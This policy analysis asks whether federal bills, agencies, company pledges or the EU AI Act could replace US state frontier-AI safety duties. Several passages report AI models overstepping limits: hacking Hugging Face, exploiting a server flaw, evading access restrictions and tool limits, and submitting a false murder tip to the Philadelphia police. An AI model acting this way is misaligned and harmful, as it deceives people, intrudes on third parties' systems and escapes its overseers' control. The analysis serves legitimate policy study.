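In September, Senators Cruz, John Thune (the Republican majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a Senate bill that would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which state laws it would displace.

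The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and its unfinished bills expire with it, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will chair the committees and decide which bills receive a hearing. That makes a floor more likely, but Democrats disagree among themselves. Trahan accepted a ceiling in both 2026 bills, while the House Democrats' AI commission said that the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

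Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, and all need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Trump has asked for a single, minimally burdensome national policy. A federal floor would not provide that, because California could keep adding duties on top of it. A broad ceiling would have trouble getting through a Democratic Congress. Any law that passes before 2029 is more likely to resemble the narrow exchange in the FRONTIER Act than the 2025 moratorium.

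## Could federal law or federal agencies replace the state duties?

A federal rule can replace a state duty only if it meets four conditions. It must cover the same companies or public bodies, bind them, have someone ready to receive the reports or enforce it, and be in force on the day the state duty ends. No existing federal programme meets all four conditions for the frontier duties. The FRONTIER Act would meet most of them for publication, audits and incident reports, but this could take up to a year after it displaced the state laws. It contains no replacement for the whistleblower rules.

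### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. It can draw on resources that no state office has, such as classified intelligence and federal experts on biological and nuclear weapons. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) cautions that the government still lacks usable arrangements for clearances and data sharing to bring that knowledge into model testing. Developers can also decline a test, and they don't have to report the results to the public.

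CAISI's position is weak. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Obernolte that would put the office into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay published after the Act appeared, describes CAISI as sidelined and short of resources and talent, and cites recent departures, including that of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

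President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second voluntary route. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that certain frontier developers may share a model with the government before public release so that officials can assess national security and cybersecurity risks. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before release (Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). Officials might learn of a dangerous hacking ability earlier this way than through SB 53, which requires a transparency report only on the day of release, but developers can legally decline to share their models.

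The executive branch has some binding powers. In the same month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Mills calls this the first use of export controls directly on model weights. Export licences control who abroad may have a model, but they don't give Americans information about its risks. LawAI argues that Congress should legislate partly because officials have had to improvise with powers never designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company affected.

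A president can also create a reporting duty by executive order, but a successor can end it. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial preparedness, to require developers to report large training runs and safety test results. That duty ended when Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. To end SB 53, by contrast, California's legislature would have to repeal it.

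### Purchasing, chatbots and automated decisions

Two April 2025 memoranda from the White House budget office partly overlap with the state purchasing rules. They bind only federal agencies, which must test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. If a California department buys a chatbot to explain disability benefits, the memoranda give the department no right to the vendor's test results, even if the vendor has already given them to a federal agency. Congress could not simply extend the memoranda to the states, because the Constitution forbids it to order state officials to run a federal programme, but it could attach similar conditions to grants to states.

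Federal law partly covers automated decisions. Lenders must already give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, or tell them how to request those reasons, whether a person or software made the decision. For loans, this covers much of what Colorado's 2026 act requires, but federal law imposes no such general duty for jobs or housing. Federal civil rights law forbids discrimination in all three areas but doesn't require employers to disclose that they used software. The Future of Privacy Forum counted five major federal proposals on chatbots by June 2026, all still bills.

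### Incident reports under existing law

The nearest federal counterpart to the state incident rules is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It requires companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours, but only once the agency's final rule is in force. The rule was due in October 2025. In June 2026, Khan noted that the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled four years after the act passed.

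Even a finished rule would miss much of what the states want to know, because the duty to report falls on the company whose systems suffer the incident. In the July hack, that company was Hugging Face. OpenAI, whose models did the hacking, would not have had to report anything under this law unless its own systems were seriously compromised. If a model deceived its developer during a test without damaging any system, that would probably not count as an incident.

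Another federal law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that voluntarily share information about cyber threats but does not require anyone to share it. The Great American AI Act would extend that law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

NHTSA could order companies nationwide to report self-driving car crashes because Congress had long ago given it power over vehicle safety. No federal agency has comparable power over frontier models.

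### Whistleblowers under existing law

No federal statute specifically protects AI workers, but several older ones help some of them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers contractors as well as employees, but it does not stop a company from dismissing them, and it does not apply to reports of a danger that breaks no law.

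The law on federal contractors is more useful, though discussions of SB 53 rarely mention it. A company that sells to the federal government may not punish an employee for telling certain recipients about a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The recipients include members of Congress, inspectors general and managers responsible for investigating misconduct. The danger does not have to be illegal or threaten 50 lives. Some frontier developers hold federal contracts, so their employees may already have wider protection under this law than under SB 53. However, a company could argue that the danger must relate to its government work, and the law does not protect employees of developers without federal contracts. It also does not require an anonymous reporting channel or monthly updates.

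### What the FRONTIER Act would put in place

The table applies the test to the bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026. It assumes that the bill's preemption clause covers existing state laws, as the sponsors intend.

| State duty | Same companies? | Binding? | Recipient or enforcer | In force when the state duty ends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Mostly; the size test differs | Yes | New Commerce official; federal and state attorneys general | No, up to a year later |
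| Transparency reports | Yes | Yes | As above | Yes, though the first ones may say little about risk |
| Yearly audits | Mostly; the size test differs | Yes | As above | Up to a year after enactment; Illinois's own audits start in 2028 |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | As above, once a reporting channel opens | No, up to 180 days later |
| Whistleblower protection | No federal duty | No | None | No |
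| Purchasing, chatbots, automated decisions | No federal duty | No | None | Not needed, since the state rules mostly stay |

The official would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the Under Secretary to issue three sets of regulations within 180 days of enactment: minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing outside verifiers, and criteria for deciding when a changed model or framework needs a new disclosure. The first set would supply the minimum standards that all three state laws lack.

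The duties grow with a company's size. Every developer that trains a model past 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. A large developer would also have to publish a framework, hire an auditor every year and register. A developer counts as large if, over the past three years, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

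The federal test differs from the states' test of $500 million in annual revenue. A company with $200 million in annual revenue that spends $400 million a year on AI would be large under the federal bill, because it spends $1.2 billion over three years, but it is not large in California. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that spends $300 million a year on AI is large in California, but its three-year spending of $900 million falls short of the federal threshold, so preemption would end its duty to have a framework. The federal test is probably better at finding companies that work at the frontier, since AI spending is a better indicator of that than sales. It would still miss a laboratory that spends billions and has almost no revenue.

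The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need a licensed verifier. Unlike an Illinois auditor, who checks only compliance, the federal verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would report directly to the government at least every six months. This would be a much stronger check than any state has, but there is no agreed method yet for weighing a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk.

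### Enforcement, and what the bill leaves weaker

The penalty would be up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so a company that published its framework 30 days late could face a penalty of $30 million. Smaller frontier developers, whom the state penalty clauses leave out, would also be liable. State attorneys general who opted in would receive incident reports and summaries of internal risks, and could sue in federal court or their own state's courts. They would have to notify the US attorney general first where feasible, and a federal suit over the same violation would put theirs on hold. Letting states sue would give some protection if the federal government preferred not to enforce the law.

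The bill also requires developers to give the Under Secretary the unredacted version of anything they redact before publication. California and New York do not require this for frameworks and transparency reports. The bill's ban on misleading statements is weaker than the states' bans because it covers only false statements that a developer knowingly makes in a transparency report.

It is unclear whether the new office could do its job. The bill funds it only through registration fees, and the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could order a special assessment after a serious incident at one of the largest developers, but the bill contains no general power to demand a company's records. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* adds that the bill does not mention CAISI, which the June draft would have given most of these responsibilities.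 The paper's doubt that a new office would do better is reasonable, because the few federal employees who know how to test frontier models work at CAISI.

Charlie Bullock had opposed passing the June draft as written, but Capitol Releases reported that he called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", while noting that it still had flaws. The bill is still changing. In August, after the OpenAI incident, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, sought to add language on containing models (Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

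A narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act*, deals only with incident reporting. The Commerce Secretary would set "capability or other thresholds" to decide which models pose significant risks. Developers of those models would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The bill could cover a small biology model that the 10^26 threshold misses. But developers would not have to report anything until the department had set its thresholds, so the bill's passage would be a poor reason to preempt a state rule immediately.

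### The missing whistleblower title

The June draft included whistleblower protection, but the FRONTIER Act does not. The draft would have barred AI companies from retaliating against employees who lawfully reported violations of federal AI law. Trahan's office presented this as one of the draft's main benefits, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would raise state rules against retaliation to a national standard. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the protection was narrower than SB 53's in one respect, because it did not require notices of employees' rights or an anonymous internal reporting channel.

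The omission is odd because the FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence. An engineer could report stolen model weights this way, and the bill would not stop the company from firing the engineer for it. California law might still protect the engineer, since the bill's preemption clause mostly does not override state retaliation law, but an engineer in a state with weaker employment law would have little protection.

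A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and Obernolte sponsored the House version. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. It would therefore cover Ben, the self-employed red-teamer whom SB 53 leaves unprotected. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days.

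This bill covers actors better than any state AI law does, and it needs no new office. DLA Piper describes the June draft as absorbing earlier bipartisan bills on whistleblowers and CAISI, so legislators have already combined the two subjects once. The standalone bill appears not to have passed either chamber by early December 2026, and like the FRONTIER Act, it expires when the current Congress ends.

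### Company proposals and the Anthropic draft

Two leading developers have written plans for federal law. In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposes that Congress turn the shared parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into national rules and then preempt the states. The plan would also require a CAISI evaluation before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up with releases.

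Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, went further. It would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, so Khan compares it to aviation safety rules.

The bill text Anthropic later circulated in Congress was more cautious. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, and The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and a court would review only a later, final order.

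The better approach depends on which mistake one fears more. A judge protects a company and its customers from a hasty or political order, but preparing a case takes days, which matters if a model is already helping someone attack a power grid.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough." That reply addresses the complaint about preemption, but not the ones about licensing and the courts.

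### A gap between the old rules and the new

Khan regards the order of events as the most acute danger in OpenAI's blueprint. Congress can end state law with a single sentence, whereas testing methods, definitions and a supply of qualified assessors take years to build. If preemption comes first, the state law is gone and the federal system does not yet work. She wrote before the FRONTIER Act existed, but its deadlines would produce a gap of just this kind, and not only for frameworks. If it became law on 1 March 2027 and courts applied the preemption clause to existing state laws, the dates would run as follows:

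- **1 March 2027.** California, New York and Illinois lose the power to enforce their rules on frameworks, transparency reports and incidents. The federal duty to publish a transparency report with each new model begins the same day. The report must include risk assessments made under the company's federal framework, but the company does not need to have one yet.
- **28 August 2027.** The Commerce Department's 180 days run out. By now it should have opened the channel for incident reports and issued its three sets of regulations.
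- **1 January 2028.** The first Illinois audit duty would have begun, had Congress not displaced it.
- **1 March 2028.** Federal frameworks, yearly audits and registration fall due.
- **One year after the first verifier receives a licence.** The very largest developers need a verifier. If the department issued that licence in June 2028, the duty would begin in June 2029.

Suppose someone stole a frontier model's weights in June 2027 and used them in an attack that injured people. Without the federal act, the developer would have to report the incident to three states. Under the act, states could not require a report, and there might not yet be a federal office to receive one. The developer would have to alert the police within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger, but it would not have to explain to any official how the theft happened.

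Developers probably would not abandon their frameworks for a year, since they would soon need new ones. The audit gap would last only two months. The larger danger is that the Commerce Department falls behind, as the cybersecurity agency did with its own reporting rule. Section 9 would keep displacing state incident rules for as long as the delay lasted.

Congress could avoid a gap between state and federal duties by preempting state rules one subject at a time, each on the day the matching federal duty takes effect. Companies would have to follow the state rules for longer, but the extra cost would be small because they would already be complying. The change would also give supporters of a single national rule a reason to get the new federal office funded and staffed on time.

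### Substitution without preemption

Each of the state laws has a federal equivalence clause, which lets a developer meet a state duty by following a federal standard that the state has approved as a substitute. According to Wilson Sonsini, California's and New York's clauses cover only incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting incidents are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that tells the office it will follow the designated federal standard does not have to report the same incident to California.

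The developer remains answerable to the state. If it chooses a federal standard with a 72-hour deadline and reports after five days, it has broken California law, although five days would have been well within California's own limit. A state could thus give legal force to federal guidance that companies would otherwise be free to ignore. The state duty also remains in law, so it can apply again if the federal standard disappears. The office can withdraw its approval, and a developer can return to the state's rule.

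Wilson Sonsini reports that under Illinois's wider clause, a federal standard must also match the state's requirements on assessing catastrophic risk and on independent audits. A single federal standard could therefore replace much more of the Illinois act, but fewer standards will qualify. For example, a federal law that dealt only with incidents could satisfy California and New York but not Illinois.

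No state appears to have approved a federal standard yet, and there is no obvious candidate. The FRONTIER Act's incident rules would be a strong candidate if Congress enacted them without section 9, because their 72-hour deadline matches the strictest state rule and their definition of an incident is wider. The bill's audits might not satisfy Illinois, because they would check only whether a company had followed its framework, and the Illinois audit covers more.

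Equivalence would spare companies much of the duplicate paperwork and avoid the gap that preemption creates. But companies would still lack the certainty of a single rule, because three state offices would each decide whether a federal standard was good enough, and they might disagree.

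## Could company commitments or European law replace them?

Many of the developers that the state laws cover had already promised to do similar things, and most of them also offer their models in the European Union, which has its own safety rules. Congress cannot preempt a company's promise or a European law, so both would remain if it preempted the state duties. But a company can weaken its promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and European law makes developers answer to EU officials rather than to state officials in California or New York.

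### What companies have promised

Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, before any law required one. These frameworks consist mostly of conditional promises. For example, a company promises to add certain safeguards before releasing a model if tests show that it could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The company's leaders usually decide whether the condition has been met.

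The Seoul commitments of May 2024 extended this practice to other companies. Signatories promised to publish a framework by a summit in France the following February and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. No state frontier law in force contains such a rule.

Anthropic's transparency proposal of July 2025 cannot replace a legal duty because it was a model for legislation that would create one. CSIS explains that Anthropic meant it to be adopted at the federal, state or international level and to apply only to the largest developers. Of the nine schemes CSIS compared, it was the only one without security measures such as protecting model weights.

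Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Under the agreement, a developer can warn its competitors about a new way around safeguards before criminals use it widely, which no state law requires it to do. However, state officials and the public do not see these warnings.

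| Arrangement | Who can join or leave | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Companies sign by choice and can withdraw | No official body; outside groups publish grades | Criticism |
| Company safety frameworks | Each company writes its own and can rewrite it | Mainly the company, sometimes with outside testers | Criticism, unless a law makes the framework binding |
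| Anthropic's 2025 proposal | Nobody joins a legislative proposal | A public authority, if a legislature adopted it | Civil penalties, if a legislature adopted it |
| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier developers that the forum admits; members can leave | The members | No public penalty |

### How well companies have kept their promises

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, grades companies on the Seoul commitments. CSIS reports that Anthropic received a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

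Some companies have plainly fallen short of their commitments. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but didn't publish it until August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety documentation, explaining that the release was experimental, and published the documentation some weeks later. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, and Mistral, a French one, both signed the commitments in Seoul. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai had no published framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

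The index is the broadest regular comparison of companies' safety practices. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, covering 37 indicators. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their scores.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks |
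|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B– |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C– |
| Z.ai | D | D– | 0.88 | D– |
| Alibaba Cloud | D– | D– | 0.87 | D– |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Small differences in score can change a grade. OpenAI missed a C+, which begins at 2.3, by 0.02. The overall grades also cover subjects that the frontier laws leave out, including military use, watermarks and user privacy. The column on safety frameworks is closer to what the state laws require.

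Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The grades are therefore informed opinions about how good a company's practices are and do not measure how often it keeps its commitments.

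The reviewers' most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful competitors carried on. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones.

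A company that pauses alone loses customers and may prevent nothing. This is a reason to prefer law, since a rule that binds every competitor removes much of the disadvantage. The companies seem to accept part of this argument. According to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, but only if well-funded developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. They did not define what would trigger the pause or who would judge. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that frontier companies later signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, and that both companies paused some training and releases but neither was stopping altogether.

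California's SB 53 was in force when Anthropic changed its policy, but it did not prevent the change because it lets developers rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic had also published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The attorney general can penalise a breach of the compliance framework much more easily than a breach of the voluntary policy, so a company has a reason to put its most ambitious promises in the voluntary document.

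Voluntary whistleblower policies have a similar weakness. The institute's reviewers found Meta's written policy reasonable but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Under SB 53, a covered employee who suffers retaliation can go to court whatever the company's policy says.

### Did SB 53 change what companies disclose?

No published study appears to compare companies' disclosures before and after SB 53 took effect. The two latest editions of the index allow a rough comparison because they fall on either side of that date and share 35 indicators. Five companies, including Meta and xAI, published fuller frameworks or updated existing ones as American and European deadlines approached, but the overall grades of OpenAI and xAI fell. The reviewers still found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who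 can stop a release.

Companies' documents can improve while their grades fall, because the grades cover much more than documents and the models became more dangerous in the meantime. The comparison also cannot separate California's influence from Europe's. A more useful study would check how specific each company was in 2025 and 2026 about each of the ten matters in SB 53, and compare companies above and below the revenue threshold.

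The clearest sign that state law shapes what companies write is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI released on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary but expressly designed to align with the three state laws. If Congress preempted those laws, OpenAI could keep the framework or delete the parts it found inconvenient.

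### Anthropic's disclosure of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published an account of unintended actions by its Claude models during testing and internal use. As no state had demanded it, the account is a good test of what voluntary disclosure can do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
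- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

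The Philadelphia police said they were one of the agencies. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached the department's site for unsolved murders. It submitted a form to say it might have information about one of the cases. The site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them.

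*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and alerted the department on 7 October. The police called the 81-day delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to report it. A 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's would have shortened only the nine days. To shorten the first 72 days, a law would have to make developers monitor their models during tests, as OpenAI asked California to require in August.

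No state law appears to have required a report. Pennsylvania has no frontier law, and New York's and Illinois's were not yet in force. The tip does not fit SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, because it injured nobody and the model deceived the police rather than its developer. It is also unclear whether Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was trained with enough computing to count as a frontier model. Nothing in Anthropic's description of the other cases suggests that they were critical safety incidents either. Voluntary disclosure therefore gave the public information that the law would have let the company keep private.

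Anthropic's earlier disclosures show that what a company reports depends on which records it searches. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic began its first review because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering records for the research organisation METR, it found runs that the search had missed, including a fourth case from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as severe.

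Anthropic first searched after a competitor's disclosure, and it found a gap in that search while preparing records for outsiders. A company less concerned with its reputation for safety might not have searched or prepared the records, and nobody outside would have known. After the October findings, Anthropic turned off internet access in its internal tests until it could show that its monitoring worked. It can decide for itself when to restore access.

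### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union, wherever they are based. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The act states these duties broadly, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. A company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but it must then show the regulator that it complies with the act in some other way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

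The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, which enforces them through its AI Office, has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. No fine on a model developer under these rules appears to be public yet.

| | State frontier laws | EU act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 for the safety duties; 10^23 for basic documentation |
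| Models below the threshold | Not covered | The regulator can designate a dangerous one |
| Revenue test | Most duties start above $500 million | None |
| Safety framework | Published, with redactions | Sent to the AI Office; a public summary where necessary |
| Outside checks | Disclosure of any outside evaluation; yearly compliance audit in Illinois from 2028 | Outside evaluation of the model under the code, with two exceptions |
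| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million to $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |

The lower threshold covers many more models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, since developers rarely disclose how much computing they use. The power to designate smaller models also addresses Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047 better than any of the state laws does.

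Europe also defines an incident more broadly. Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A single death counts, as does the theft of model weights even if it has harmed no one. The state laws cover such a theft only once it has led to harm. But the states' 24-hour deadline for immediate danger to life is shorter than any of Europe's.

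An outside evaluation under the code examines the model itself, unlike the Illinois compliance audit. The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Developers could use the second exception often because few such evaluators exist. CSIS notes that companies thought the code's requirement went beyond the act. Yoshua Bengio, who led the group that drafted the code's measures on reducing risk, said that companies should not "grade their own homework".

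### What Americans would gain from European rules

If the AI Office made a developer fix a safeguard meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons, people in Ohio who used the same model would benefit too. A company with worldwide revenue of $20 billion could be fined $600 million. The Commission can also demand documents and test a model itself, which no state office can do under the frontier laws. It can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market.

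The European duties would also continue if the state laws ended. If an American judge struck down SB 53's framework rule as compelled speech, the developer's obligations under EU law would not change.

Under the EU AI Act, incident reports go to the AI Office and national authorities in Europe. The office doesn't have to forward them to California or Washington, and the act restricts what officials can do with confidential information. An American emergency agency might learn of a stolen model only if the developer chose to tell it. It is unclear how hard the office would pursue an incident that harmed only Americans, because the act exists to protect people in the European Union.

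Companies can also limit the reach of the European rules by releasing a model in the United States first, or by keeping it out of Europe altogether, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. A model that a company uses only inside its American offices probably falls outside the act, whereas the state laws require summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. European whistleblower law would do little to help an engineer in San Francisco fired from a job under an American contract. Europe also has no counterpart to the rules on what a California or Connecticut agency must check before buying a chatbot.

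Americans have no vote on whether the EU AI Act's rules continue. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems. The proposal did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models, but European legislators could still change it for reasons unrelated to safety in the United States.

A state could obtain some of the benefit by requiring developers to send it a copy of any incident report they file in Brussels about a model available to its residents. This would add little work, because the developer would already have written the report. States cannot currently accept a European filing in place of their own, because their equivalence clauses cover only federal standards. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its current preemption clause, states would probably lose the power to require these copies.
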